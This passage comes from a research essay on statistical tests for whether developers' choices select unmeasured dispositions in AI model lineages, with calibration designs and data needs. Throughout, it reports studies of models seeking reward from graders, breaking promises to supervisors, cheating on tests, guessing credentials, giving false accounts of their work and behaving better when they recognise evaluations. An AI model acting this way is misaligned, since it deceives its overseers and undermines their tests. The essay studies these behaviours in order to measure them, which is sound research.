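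Spiro concedes that even the stricter counts are upper bounds. Unlike species in separate lineages, researchers can learn from each other's solutions, because they read papers from other fields and attend the same conferences. The list also contains only features that groups invented at least three times, so we don't know how many inventions appeared only once. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much repetition to expect by chance.

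Spiro also estimates that convergence is about 50,000 times more intense in AI than in biology, after dividing the number of inventions by the number of lineages. Most of that figure comes from the difference in the number of lineages, because Spiro counts about 20 major research groups in AI and millions of species in biology, and a million divided by 20 is already 50,000.

Shared design problems and shared knowledge seem to best explain the repeated inventions. Engineers who need a network to handle long inputs look for ways to make it give more weight to the relevant parts, so their new designs tend to use attention even before anyone compares the results. Selection probably explains much of the later spread, as other groups adopted the designs that worked. To show this, a researcher would have to compare the later use of these features with that of inventions that engineers tried and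 abandoned. Neither the invention nor the spread of these features is a good guide to dispositions that nobody measured, because engineers deliberately looked for these features and tested whether they helped.

### Errors that several models share

Correlated errors are closer to an unmeasured disposition, since no developer wants them. In a companion study, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 resolved questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, which Spiro interprets as a sign that the models fail in the same ways.

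That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, because all forecasters face the same outcomes. Suppose an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and half the questions resolve to "yes". Two forecasters who pick probabilities uniformly at random would then have errors with a correlation of 0.75, because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is "yes" and too high whenever it is "no". Other definitions of error would reduce this effect, but a surprising event would still make every forecaster wrong at once.

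Spiro's more informative finding is that the models' forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as people's forecasts had been before ChatGPT existed. Those people could not have learned these biases from the models, so the models probably learned them from human text. This favours shared inputs over selection as the explanation. Selection should, if anything, have reduced the errors, because developers have good reason to prefer accurate forecasters.

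### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured preferences in 18 open and five proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or $5,000, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair 20 times, reversing the order half the time. For each model, they then calculated the set of outcome scores that best predicted its choices. More capable models had scores more similar to each other's, even when the models came from different companies.

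Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text causes the increase. Part of it may also come from measurement, because they found that small models choose less consistently, and inconsistent choices make any two models look less alike. If two models' real preferences correlate at 0.9 but half the variation in each one's scores is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.45. Large models could therefore seem to converge just because their scores contain less noise.

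Selection among releases is a weaker explanation. Meta released all the Llama models tested, which ranged from one billion to 405 billion parameters. Its choice of which models to release cannot explain why the larger ones agree more with other companies' models, unless it chose among candidates more strictly, or by different criteria, at larger sizes. A simpler explanation is that larger models absorb more from the shared text. Similar feedback training could have the same effect, and a tester could check this by offering each model the same choices before and after that training. If the models' preferences were alike before the training, the feedback did not create the similarity.

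A different check could use *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), which measures how models value politicians, companies and countries, and reports clear differences in whom they favour. The dashboard also covers sports and Pokémon. Developers and users may well care how a model rates politicians, but hardly anyone would choose a model for how it rates Pokémon. If models from separate companies agree about Pokémon as closely as they do about politicians, shared training text is the likely cause of both. If they agree much more closely about politicians, selection could explain the difference, as could feedback training that several companies aimed at political answers.

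## Can the tests be checked where selection is known?

Outsiders can't be certain why several companies' models share a habit, so they can't use commercial lineages to check whether a test for selection gives the right answer. Geneticists check new tests on simulated populations, where they set the strength of selection themselves. Haller and Messer checked the asymptotic McDonald–Kreitman test this way, and Karjus and colleagues did the same for the Frequency Increment Test.

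With AI models, an experimenter can go further and train real lineages with known histories. In some lineages, the experimenter picks the most flattering sibling in each generation as the next parent, and in others picks the parent at random. A third set also has random parents, but all its models are trained on flattering text. A reliable test should detect selection for flattery only in the lineages where the experimenter chose flattering models.

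### How much change should selection produce?

Animal and plant breeders measure selection by the selection differential, S, which is the parents' average for a trait minus the whole population's average. Suppose six sibling models score 40, 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60 for flattery, an average of 50. A developer builds the next generation on the top two, whose average is 58, so S is 8 points.

The next generation usually moves by less than S. A model's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions the tester happened to ask, and its descendants don't inherit that luck. The breeder's equation allows for this:

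R = h²S,

where R is the expected change in the average and h², as in Lande's test, is the inherited share of the variation. If h² is 0.5, the average should rise by 4 points, to 54.

The Price equation gives the same total change for this step, 4 points. If the top two models have three successors each and the others have none, the selection term, Cov(f/f̄, z), is 8 points, the same as S. The other term, the average difference between successors and their parents, is −4 points.

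Suppose the new training text also makes every successor 3 points more flattering, so the average rises by 7 points instead of 4. Someone who knew only the selection differential and the total rise would calculate h² as 7/8 and overestimate how much of the trait the models inherit. A comparison line with random parents and the same text would expose the mistake by rising about 3 points without selection.

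The breeder's equation makes a prediction that can be wrong, whereas the Price equation is true of any population by definition, so no experiment can refute it. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the Price equation as a way to account for past changes in a model, not to forecast future ones.

### A judge that chose a model's training data

In 2026 a researcher tried forecasting with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to have a particular value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency towards insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the researcher trained the model on those. The researcher then measured the value on separate prompts. For gambling, this was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, it was how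 insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The forecasts estimated the selection differential by multiplying two measurements, spread and agreement. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. Suppose three of the six answers choose the risky gamble and score 1, while the other three score 0. The spread is 0.5. If the judge's preferences match the scores perfectly, agreement is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. This judge would keep two risky answers, whose average score of 1 is 0.5 above the average for all six. If all six answers had the same score, the spread would be zero and no judge could change the value by choosing among them.

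Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual selection differentials (R² = 0.80). Forecasts of the value itself were also much more accurate than assuming no change.

| Forecast | Average error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next round, from the answers the judge kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| End of the run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

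The long forecast beats its benchmark by more because most of the change happened in the first few rounds, and the value then levelled off. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the value was stuck. When the researcher added answers from the base model, the spread recovered and the value moved again. In another run, the value had climbed near the top of the scale, and it came back down when the researcher replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer. Each result comes from a single experiment.

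The researcher also simulated runs with random errors in the measurement of the value, the judge's choices and the effect of training. The simulated runs ended about as far apart as the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.387 compared with 0.370. A tester could calculate what drift alone would do by running a similar simulation with the judge's agreement set to zero.

The experiment covered only two values, in short runs of models with four and seven billion parameters, and each round trained the model on only a few selected answers. The judge chose among answers, so the results don't directly apply to a developer's choice among finished models. The researcher also knew what the judge had chosen, while the tests have to infer selection without knowing this. But because the experiment recorded the judge's choices, someone could check the tests by running them on the measured values alone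 and then comparing the results with those choices.

One set of runs, which differed only in their random seed, would probably mislead some of the tests. The value rose in some runs and fell in others. The judge's agreement depended on the answers available, which changed as the model trained, so small chance differences early on could reverse the direction of selection. A tester who counted how many lineages moved each way would see the split expected under drift, even though a judge selected in every round.

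Models that judge themselves can also diverge. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a post about what it calls a toy project, describes having a small Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and using the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The original model always said it was Qwen3.5, but the trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. An experimenter therefore needs many lineages with each history, because one or two could misrepresent what that history usually produces.

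### Checking a measurement on models with known aims

A test for selection also depends on measuring the disposition correctly, and experimenters can check the measurement on known cases too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This tendency is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

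The researchers tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy to believe the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader supposedly prefers, the model puts the grader's preference above users'.

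To check the method, researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early method, which used documents describing only one party's preference, failed the check because the models' coding style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

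Setting two parties' preferences against each other largely solved this problem. The method identified the right party for two of the three models in all four sets of coding tasks. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets. Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training more than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. They also tried the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

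They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more at the late stage than at the early one. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, the results changed comparatively little. These comparisons serve as a neutral reference, because if the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents, their responses to the other parties should have grown as well.

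The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested only the late model that believed the grader rewards honesty would have found it fairly honest. The comparison revealed a disposition that an ordinary honesty test could have missed.

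But all four stages come from a single run, so the results don't show how often the same training would produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

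In theory, training on more varied tasks might favour reward-seeking more strongly, because attention to the grader can earn reward in every kind of task, while a narrower trick earns it in only one. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. An experimenter could test this by training sibling models with equal computation but different numbers of task types. To find out what caused any difference, the experimenter might use Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

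### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Selection can make a disposition more common even if that disposition isn't what people or graders preferred. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a child's toy containing balls of several sizes and layers with holes of decreasing size. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects for small size, because size determines which balls fall through. The result is selection of green balls but not selection for greenness, since painting a large ball green would not help it through a small hole.

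Soubki and colleagues give the example of silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Other researchers have since pointed out that some of these traits already existed in the fur-farm foxes that Belyaev's animals descended from. Experimenters therefore need to compare their results with the starting population even when they know exactly what they selected for.

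Their other example, the long-tailed widowbird, is less suitable. They present the male's half-metre tail as a trait that goes along with fitness without increasing it. But in the experiment they cite, a researcher cut feathers from some males' tails and glued them onto others', and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Lengthening the tail was enough to attract mates, so mate choice, at least, selected for long tails.

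The same distinction applies within AI training. In one of their simulations, Soubki and colleagues gave each possible answer a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that had no effect on reward. Training made the trait more frequent when it was more common among high-quality answers, and rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones. This was selection of the trait, but the selection was only for quality.

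In their arithmetic experiment, by contrast, deference itself earned reward. Their example question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the runs where deference spread, the suggestions were right at least half the time, so following them earned more reward than guessing. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects for a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. By that standard, training selected for deference, though nobody intended it.

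A developer who wants to remove a disposition such as deference needs to know whether it earns reward itself. If it does, the developer has to change the training tasks so that deference is no longer rewarded. If it only accompanies another quality that earns reward, the developer can keep rewarding that quality but add good answers that aren't deferential.

### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

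*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection of a trait through an imperfect test. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs. Each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it really does. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models that do well on the test are more likely to have descendants, regardless of how much harm their beliefs do.

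If the two scores are uncorrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. This share rose to an average of 34.7% after selection. If the scores are perfectly correlated, no belief is deceptive at the start or at the end. The final share stayed between 19% and 21% when Eicher varied how strongly test results influenced reproduction. In these runs, descendants were exact copies of their parents, so selection could only change the proportions of the original models. Eicher concludes that drift and the starting population largely determined the outcome.

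In another version, 10% of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection probably explains only part of this difference, because the 31.8% includes every belief that looks good and does harm, including some from the other clusters, while the 10% covers only the deceptive cluster.

When Eicher allowed beliefs to mutate, stronger selection raised the test scores much further, but the models' real value fell slightly. Beliefs that looked bad on the test could still spread if the questions that triggered them also triggered beliefs that looked good. Better evaluators alone reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell too. Combining mutation, improving evaluators and tests that changed over time reduced that share by 8.7 points without a significant fall in scores.

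The simulation treats beliefs as separate units with fixed effects and assumes that all evaluators are alike, so its percentages are weak evidence about real models. It would still be useful for checking tests, because it records the true cause of every change.

### Which tests can separate the two?

Suppose developers choose models for helpfulness alone, and helpfulness and flattery have a correlation of 0.6 among the candidates. If the models they keep are on average one standard deviation more helpful than the rest of the group, those models will also be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering. A McDonald–Kreitman table, a rate test or the Frequency Increment Test could detect the rise in flattery, but none of them could show that developers had been selecting for helpfulness instead.

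When one trait changes as a side effect of selection for another, the correlation between them across lineages can stay much as it is among siblings. A significant rate test together with an ordinary correlation would therefore fit selection of flattery as a side effect of selection for helpfulness. It would also fit selection for flattery with helpfulness as the side effect. The result is a clue that one trait was a side effect, but it doesn't show which trait the developers preferred.

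Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a more direct method in 1983. Their regression relates the number of descendants to several traits at once and estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. In the example, helpfulness would have a positive effect and flattery an effect near zero. The method works only if the tester has measured the trait developers selected for. If they selected models for long answers and nobody recorded length, the tester could wrongly conclude that they selected for flattery.

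An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the disposition, as the researcher did with the widowbirds' tails. For example, the experimenter could add compliments to a model's answers or remove them, without changing anything else, and ask users to choose between the two versions. If users prefer the version with compliments, their choices select for flattery. To find out whether training does the same, the experimenter could give both versions to the reward model that scores answers.

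Checking the tests on risk-taking, or on any other disposition that doesn't show in a single answer, would require pairs of models that differ only in that disposition. Such pairs are hard to produce because fine-tuning for one trait often changes others. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by training two copies of a model on closely matched documents with opposite messages, so most side effects of the fine-tuning should have been the same in both.

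### A calibration study

An experimenter could measure how often each test is wrong by starting with one small open model and creating 100 lineages with each of four histories. In each generation, the experimenter would fine-tune ten siblings from the current parent and pick one as the next parent. If the siblings' flattery scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, we can roughly calculate what should happen in the rate test after five generations.

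| How the experimenter picks the parent | Effect of the text per generation | Expected rise in flattery | Rate test reports selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most flattering of ten | none | 15.4 points | 99% |
| Best programmer of ten | none | 4.6 points | 17% |
| At random | none | 0 | 5% |
| At random | +1.5 points | 7.5 points | 39% |

The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the most flattering sibling adds about 3.1 points of flattery per generation. Choosing the best programmer adds about 0.9 points, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between programming skill and flattery. The lineages chosen for programming represent selection on an unmeasured disposition, because the experimenter never looks at flattery when choosing.

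Without a correction for the training text, the rate test would indicate selection more than twice as often in the lineages with flattering text as in those where flattery rose through its link with programming. These false positives would be more common in longer lineages. After 20 generations, the test would detect selection in 54% of the lineages selected for programming, but it would also indicate selection in 92% of those with flattering text and parents chosen at random.

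These figures are based on the assumptions that changes follow a bell curve, that successors inherit their parent's score in full and that the correlation between traits stays the same. The experiments with judges and self-rewards suggest that real training can depart from such assumptions, so the study should use real models as well as formulas. It would apply every test to the same lineages and count each test's false alarms and misses. The person running the tests should not know each lineage's history.

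The number of lineages determines how precisely the study can measure error rates. If a test gives no false alarms in 20 lineages without selection, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 such lineages, the upper limit is 3%. The sign test and the correlation test would need a larger study because they use several lineages at once, and 100 lineages would provide only ten separate groups of ten.

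The design requires 20,000 fine-tuning runs. If each takes five minutes on one processor, the total is about 1,700 processor-hours, roughly a ninth of what Chang and colleagues cite for training a seven-billion-parameter model once.

The lineages without flattering text need text that has no effect on flattery, and deleting flattering examples may not achieve this. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and found that models acquired these behaviours largely from the teacher model that wrote their training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. The experimenter should therefore use a teacher without a tendency to flatter, then train some unselected models to confirm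 that their average flattery stays the same.

The error rates would show how strongly a positive result supports selection. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of the lineages with selection, 5% of those with drift alone and 40% of those with biased text. If the same rates applied to a commercial lineage, a positive result would favour selection over drift by 16 to 1, but over biased text by only 2 to 1.

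## What data would the tests need?

In a calibration study, the experimenter records everything that happens to each lineage. Commercial developers have little reason to keep such complete records, and outsiders see only a small part of what they do keep. A tester would need six kinds of record.

| Record | What a tester could infer from it |
|---|---|
| Parentage of weights, data and outputs | How many generations and independent lineages there are, and whether chance changes accumulate |
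| Several sibling runs per generation | How much a disposition varies by chance |
| Rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them | How much people's choices changed a disposition, and which trait they were choosing for |
| Saved weights of old models | How earlier generations answer questions that nobody asked at the time |
| A fixed set of disposition and neutral probes | How much a disposition changed compared with trivial preferences |
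| A log of changes to data and training | How much of a change is biased variation |

### Measuring selection directly

The tests have to infer selection because the tester sees only the models that people kept. With records of the rejected candidates, the tester could measure selection. For example, if a developer trains five candidates and releases the last one, the tester would need records of the other four.

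| Candidate | Programming score | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 72 | 54 |
| 3 | 74 | 52 |
| 4 | 76 | 56 |
| 5 (released) | 80 | 58 |

The average flattery score is 54, so the selection differential is 4 points. The tester can calculate this without a null model, but needs the developer's reasons for the choice to interpret it. If the developer chose candidate 5 because it was the best at programming, the flattery was a side effect. Among these candidates, each extra point for programming is associated with about 0.74 more points of flattery, which predicts a rise of 4.2 points. If the developer chose candidate 5 because trial users liked its tone, selection for flattery is more plausible. Either way, a single choice is weak evidence, because a random pick would give the same result 20% of the time.

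Developers also discard abandoned runs, unused data mixes and snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training. A complete record would include all of these, because selection can act on any of them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

The log of training changes matters just as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes training tasks that showed a login screen but supplied no password, and inadvertently rewarded models for guessing one. In a later test on different tasks, every production Claude model looked for or guessed credentials every time. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed them from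 future runs. If the next models guess fewer passwords, this change will be the obvious explanation, but a tester who didn't know about it might conclude that Anthropic had selected more cautious candidates.

### Putting new questions to old models

If the weights of an old model survive, a tester can measure a disposition that nobody thought of when the model was new. The tester also needs the settings and standing instructions that the company gave the model, since both affect its answers. It is best to test all the generations together, because Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

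Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and used fixed probes to measure how their dispositions changed. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the overall score didn't move, but two dispositions shifted clearly. One was self-interest, a model's tendency to seek more resources or influence than its task requires. When Kaplan wrote new questions for those two, the estimated effect on self-interest fell from about 18 points to 12, as one would expect when a researcher picks a disposition because its first result was large.

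This problem is harder for a tester looking for unmeasured dispositions. Suppose the tester checks 100 dispositions and picks the one that changed most between two releases. Retesting with new questions corrects for luck in the first set of questions but not for luck in training, because the tester is measuring the same unusual model again. To check for luck in training, the tester needs siblings of the two releases or a separate lineage.

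The tester should also withhold the probes from developers. A developer who sees the scores may use them to choose candidates or adjust the training, and the disposition is no longer unmeasured if that happens. Anthropic says that, except where noted, its evaluations use different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from its training. This reduces the risk that a model learns the test, but the company still learns from the results which faults to fix.

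Published probes can also affect the generations unequally, because a new model may have been trained on text about a test that didn't exist when its predecessor was trained. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-searching test leaked into papers and blog posts. In some cases, the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Withholding probes is harder with closed models, because anyone who queries one sends the questions to its developer. A tester could use each set of questions only once, or a third party could hold the weights and run the probes.

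### When the same probe measures different things

The same question can measure different dispositions in different generations. Suppose a flattery test shows models 100 flawed business plans and counts how many they praise. The old model notices the flaw in 50 plans and the new one in 90. Both praise every plan that looks sound to them and 30% of the plans whose flaws they notice, so the old model praises 65 plans and the new one 37. Flattery appears to have fallen by 28 points, although only the ability to spot flaws has changed. The tester could avoid this by first asking each model, in a neutral way, whether each plan is sound, and comparing the models only on plans whose flaws both notice.

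Refusals can distort the comparison too. In Kaplan's experiment, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and the other's by 31 points when its reasoning was off. If a tester leaves out refusals and the refusal rate changes between generations, the scores for the two generations come from different sets of questions. The tester should keep separate counts of refusals, misunderstood questions and attempts that end without an answer. In one experiment, 30–40% of the probes had at least one attempt in which Kaplan's fine-tuned reasoning model used up its text allowance without answering.

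The amount of reasoning before an answer can have an even larger effect. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, self-interested answers increased by about 30 points with reasoning off, but by only about 1 point with reasoning on. Even the model that Kaplan trained only on correct advice gave the desired answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. A new release that reasons first can therefore seem less self-interested than an old one that answers immediately, even if the underlying tendency hasn't changed. Where possible, testers should run both generations with reasoning on and off.

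Finally, a tester usually needs another AI model to judge thousands of answers. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases largely cancel if they affect both generations equally. The biases may not cancel if the judge belongs to the family under test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. So the tester should use one judge for every generation, preferably from an unrelated family, and should not compare old published scores with new ones from a different judge.

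### Models that recognise tests

Test results for a lineage can also be misleading if its models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose two generations both flatter users in 20% of conversations they recognise as tests and 50% of all others. If the old model recognises 30% of the tests and the new one recognises 80%, measured flattery falls from 41% to 26%, even though the rate in ordinary conversations is still 50%.

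Newer models seem to recognise tests better. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant telling them apart perfectly. In each of the three closed families, the newest model scored highest, above the oldest by 0.13 for Anthropic, 0.05 for OpenAI and 0.11 for Google. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

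A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Kaplan's probes looked very much like tests, yet the most test-like questions about self-interest showed no more or less change than the others. Anthropic's results, however, suggest that recognising a test can affect behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal signals of test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse.

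The effect may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line calling the task part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The two generations differ by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so one sentence in the prompt doubled the apparent change in the disposition. The result comes from a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

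Testers would find it hard to correct for test recognition using published figures. Anthropic looks for signs inside its models that recognition affected a choice, and its system card for Mythos 5.2 reports such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Counting how often models mention being tested can miss cases, because Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, doesn't always say when it recognises a test. Developers also measure recognition in different ways, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), so a tester can't simply compare their figures.

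A tester could instead run every probe in two versions, one that looks like an exam and one adapted from a real conversation. If a disposition changes between generations only in the exam version, test recognition is the likely cause. The tester should also try several wordings, because Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for working well on one model could underestimate another model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale.

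Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests making tests harder to recognise by removing details of evaluations from training data, but says the idea still needs experiments. If a developer did this between two releases, the tester would need to know, because the change could make the newer model behave worse on tests even if its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

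### How many models are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting selection that occurred. Suppose siblings' flattery scores again have a standard deviation of 2 points, and developers' choices add 1 point per generation. That increase is about the size of the side effect in the calibration study when the experimenter chose the best programmer.

To allow for biased variation, the tester trains r unselected siblings of each release and subtracts their average score from the release's score. If a score is the percentage of flattering answers to n independent probes, and about half the answers are flattering, its measurement error has a standard deviation of 50/√n points. The variance of one difference is then

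(2² + 50²/n) × (1 + 1/r).

Averaging over several lineages and generations divides this variance by the total number of releases. The table gives statistical power at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the tester already knows how much siblings vary.

| Lineages | Generations | Siblings per generation | Probes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2,500 | 15% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 250,000 | 17% |
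| 1 | 5 | 20 | 2,500 | 16% |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 2,500 | 43% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2,500 | 61% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 2,500 | 81% |

Using a hundred times as many probes raises the power by only two percentage points. More probes measure each model more precisely, but they can't show whether another training run would have produced a different model. Extra siblings also soon stop helping, because they make the baseline more precise without adding more developer choices to test. To detect weak selection, the tester needs about 50 releases. These could come from ten lineages of five generations each, provided the lineages are independent and selection acts on them in the same direction.

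Strong selection is much easier to detect. If the developer always picks the most flattering of ten candidates, which adds about 3.1 points per generation, the design in the first row has 79% power.

Even 2,500 probes are harder to write than it sounds, because rewording a question doesn't create an independent one. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest in six versions each and treated them as 30 observations, not 180. With 30 observations, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points in a model whose answers varied little and about 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift would take four times as many questions.

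Kaplan also found direct evidence that testing one model more thoroughly can give false confidence. On some traits, internal measurements of two models with different training seeds differed by up to about 20% of the shift that fully harmful training caused. Changing the test prompts moved the measurements by only 1–3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow. But the two models' behaviour agreed within the margin of error, so the training seed may matter less for some measurements than for others.

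### Which records exist now?

The best public records of sibling runs come from small open models. For the Pythia family, researchers have published the training text, many snapshots from training, and the sibling runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared. These records are good evidence of variation within one generation, but snapshots from a single run aren't successive generations. For the Olmo family, developers have published data and several successive releases. No public family appears to have several generations, several siblings in each, and a record of the candidates its developers rejected.

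Hugging Face has far more lineages but less information about each. Uploaders name a model's parent themselves, and Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models have a model card. Models with recorded relatives almost always have one, though some cards are only a few characters long. Creation dates are useless for models uploaded before March 2022 because the site gave them all the same date. A gap in the recorded family tree may reflect missing documentation rather than a real break in descent, according to the newsletter Complexity Thoughts. Methods that infer family trees from weights can fill some of these gaps, but they can't recover models that nobody uploaded.

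Laboratories' system cards contain the most detailed behavioural results for commercial models. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5 scored the results on several dozen scales, including sycophancy. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. But each release is a single trained model, so even thousands of sessions can't show how much other models trained the same way would have differed. The sessions also mostly cover dispositions that the company already monitors.

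The same card compares how often models gave a clearly false account of their own work during training. On shared tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that each model trained on a different mix of tasks, which may account for some of the differences. A tester might want to analyse a series like this, but would need the log of training changes to interpret the fall.

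Shared tools make it easier to compare models from different companies. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to compare its models with those of other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* publishes its exact prompts and lets anyone download the results, so a tester could repeat its questions on later models. But it covers six models from five companies, too few to follow any lineage, and it drops refusals from the scores. Audits with a shared tool are comparable over time only if the scenarios, settings and judge also stay the same.

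Old weights are more likely to be preserved, at least at one company. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. When the policy appeared, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything they had seen at other laboratories.

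The promise doesn't cover rejected candidates unless the company itself used them widely, and it doesn't give outsiders access to the weights. With an archive of released models alone, a tester could measure how a disposition changed but couldn't tell which alternatives the company turned down.

### Which tests could outsiders run today?

Outsiders can already run some version of every test, but for commercial models they would have to guess at important inputs.

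| Test | What an outsider can do now | What a laboratory would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald–Kreitman test, or a ratio of functional to neutral change | Run it on small open models and train the siblings | Siblings of commercial models and the checks they had to pass |
| Rate test | Score the available releases and borrow an estimate of chance variation from an open family | The actual variation between siblings |
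| Frequency Increment Test | Apply it to families on Hugging Face or a series of available releases | Retired models and the effect of each change in training data |
| Sign test across lineages | Count how many companies' models changed in the same direction | Sources of data, including other companies' outputs |
| Comparison of models' traits with their numbers of descendants | Run it on Hugging Face | Scores for unreleased candidates |

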